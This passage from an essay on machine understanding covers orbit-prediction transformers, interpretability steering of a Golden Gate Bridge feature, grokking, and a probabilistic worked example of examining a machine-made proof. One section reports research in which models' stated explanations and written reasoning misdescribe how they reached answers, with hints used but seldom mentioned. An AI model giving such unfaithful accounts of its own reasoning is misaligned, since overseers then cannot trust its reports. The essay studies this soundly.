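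The main objection to the orbit study is that its training set-up made the law unnecessarily hard to learn. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the model no information about which bins were next to each other. The model had to learn this from scratch and did so only roughly. Without an accurate representation of position, it could hardly learn a force that depends on distance.

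Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on plain coordinates, adding random noise so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions a model could see. Then they used linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network matches some quantity, such as the force. An R² score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Past positions visible | Match with the force | Match with the shape of the ellipse |
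|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with a long context fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, while the model with a short context calculated the force. The ellipse-fitting model made better long-range predictions, just as LOOK-UP outscored EQUATION. Somebody looking for the model that used Newton's idea would therefore have picked the wrong one by comparing only scores.

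This shows that a transformer can represent the force, but the researchers did a lot to bring it about. For a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*Δ*t*²

where *r* is now the planet's position and *a* its acceleration. A model that sees two positions lacks only the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, so it can hardly predict well without calculating something equivalent. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's mechanics needs two, much as BACON's programmers knew which columns to supply. Their simulated planets also all circled a star of the same mass, so the model had no opportunity to learn that a heavier star pulls harder. They expect a model that represents the force to cope better with unfamiliar cases, but they describe this as speculation.

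Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on the board game Othello. Nearly all their proposed moves were legal. When the team trained one of the models further to draw the board, it often got some of the pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The model seemed to have kept track of the board only as far as its training task required. Even so, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves later correctly identified which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without that earlier training.

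Language models can do well on some unfamiliar physical problems. In an example from Vafa, reported in the Harvard Gazette, models are asked in what order to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and some grass so that the marble balances on top. They get this right, though the question was presumably not in their training text. A single success or failure at transfer is therefore weak evidence about a model in general. A system that succeeds across many unfamiliar tasks is less likely to rely on a shortcut that works only for its training task.

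### Looking for an internal model

Vafa and colleagues point out that several different representations of the world may be readable from a network's internal numbers, and that a linear probe doesn't show which of them the network uses. To find out whether the network uses a representation, researchers have to change that representation and see whether the network's behavior changes.

Researchers at Anthropic did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, in an experiment from 2024 that Beckmann and Queloz use as their main example. In simplified form, it went as follows:

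1. The researchers ran the model on many texts and recorded the activity in one of its layers, which is a long list of numbers for each piece of text.
2. Each number plays a part in representing many different things, so they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few items from a very large set. These items are called features.
3. They looked at which inputs activated each feature most. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was a name, a description in another language or a picture.
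4. They checked that nothing else activated this feature as strongly. Otherwise it might have stood for bridges or landmarks in general.
5. They forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and talked to the model. When they asked about its physical form, it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

The last step shows that the feature affects what the model says. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model has something that works like a concept of the bridge. Having such a concept is the lowest of their three levels of understanding. Understanding bridges in the working sense requires much more, including knowing what happens if a cable snaps.

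Their evidence for the highest level, at which a model relies on a principle instead of memorised facts, includes grokking, in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples suddenly begins, after much more training, to get new ones right. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was addition on an imaginary clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 makes 37, and they trained it on less than a third of the 12,769 possible sums. The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle and add them by combining the angles. In this small domain, it had changed from something like LOOK-UP into something like EQUATION.

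Roitblat would resist any comparison with understanding. He argues that language models contain only statistical relations between words, since engineers trained them to guess the next word, and that showing anything deeper would take extraordinary evidence. Beckmann and Queloz reply that knowing what a system was trained to do doesn't tell us how it does it. The clock network supports their reply, because nobody gave it the method of rotations. Its training rewarded correct answers and penalised large weights (the numbers that set the strength of a network's connections). Nanda and colleagues found that it needed this penalty to get beyond memorising. But this is a tiny network with a simple task, and nobody has analysed a model's reasoning about quantum gravity in the same detail.

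Beckmann and Queloz also accept that language models memorise passages and use crude rules of thumb. They think these methods exist alongside the better ones, even within a single model, so the useful question is which method produced a particular answer. This would help explain why ChatGPT could convert kilograms to pounds correctly but still get the riddle wrong. It also means finding a good mechanism for one task is little reason to expect one for another.

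Features are also imperfect evidence. Researchers disagree about whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses, and a feature's label may fit a thousand examples but fail on others. A person's expectations can also influence the label. For now, internal evidence is most convincing when a researcher correctly predicts how changing a feature will change the model's answers.

### Can a machine say how it did it?

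It would be much easier to ask the machine how it reached its answer, and Deutsch's demand for a story depends on machines being able to tell us. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the Anthropic study that found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning its rhymes, also examined how the model added 36 and 59. The model used two processes at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it had to end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it instead described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

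The model presumably learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, and learned to do addition by whatever method gave right answers in training. Its account was a good explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95, which a teacher would accept from a pupil, but it was false as a description of how the model got the answer. Krenn's referee asks about the theory, so this finding barely weakens that test. It is a serious problem for Altman's question about GPT-8, which relied on the machine's own account.

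Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by including hints about the answers in their questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

People also give false accounts of their own thinking. Psychologists call this confabulation when the person sincerely believes the account. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. The shoppers gave reasons such as the quality of the knit. None of them mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested that it could have mattered, nearly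 all denied it.

A model's false account of how it adds doesn't show that it fails to understand addition, just as the shoppers' false explanations don't show that they failed to understand stockings. The model and the shoppers both seem to have given the sort of reason that usually makes sense in such a situation. Still, a mathematician who has worked on a proof for a year remembers much of the work, and has notes and colleagues to correct her. A model that describes its work in a new conversation may have no record of it. If a developer has kept the drafts and failed attempts, an examiner should compare the model's account with them.

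### A worked case

Suppose a machine submits a new proof that the points of every network in a certain family can be coloured with five colours so that no two linked points share a colour. An examiner starts with a probability of 0.2 that the machine understands the proof, meaning that it knows which steps depend on which assumptions and what would change without them. She then makes seven checks. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each is conditional on all the results in the rows above it.

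| Result of the check | Rival explanation tested | Probability if it understands | Probability if not | Probability of understanding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the proof, which took three attempts | Blind luck | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| A search finds the main idea in an earlier paper | Borrowing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| The machine teaches the proof to a mathematician and satisfies a referee | Printing a proof it can't explain | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
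| It is right about eight of ten altered versions of the theorem | Memorised explanations | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| It misapplies a key step in a neighbouring problem | A trick that works only here | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| It gives a plausible story of how it found the proof | None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Suppressing a feature for one assumption disrupts only the steps that need it | A representation it doesn't use | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

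The earlier paper lowers the probability that the machine understands, because a machine that doesn't understand is more likely to need somebody else's idea. The paper doesn't lower it very far, since people who understand their proofs borrow ideas too. Teaching raises the probability only moderately, because a machine that has got this far without understanding is probably good at sounding like a mathematician.

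The machine's answers to altered versions of the problem are the strongest evidence. The examiner might ask whether four colours would be enough, or which step fails if one point may have an extra link, and she makes the machine answer before anyone has worked out the truth. The machine's story of how it reached its result is not evidence, because it would be equally likely to produce one whether or not it understood. The story would have been some evidence if she had checked it against the machine's drafts.

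Together, the seven results multiply the odds that the machine understands by about 47. Someone who started with a probability of 0.01 would end at about 0.32, and might reasonably ask for more checks. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience could accept every row of the table and still say that it is about something other than understanding.

How much the misapplied step should count against the machine depends on what kind of mistake it was. The examiner can point out the condition that the machine overlooked and set three more problems like it. If the machine now checks the condition each time, the mistake looks like Kramnik's when he missed the checkmate, and the examiner should restore most of the lost probability. If it agrees but misapplies the step again, the mistake looks more like KataGo's with the rings, and the examiner should go back to the proof and find out whether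 the machine ever knew why that step was allowed.
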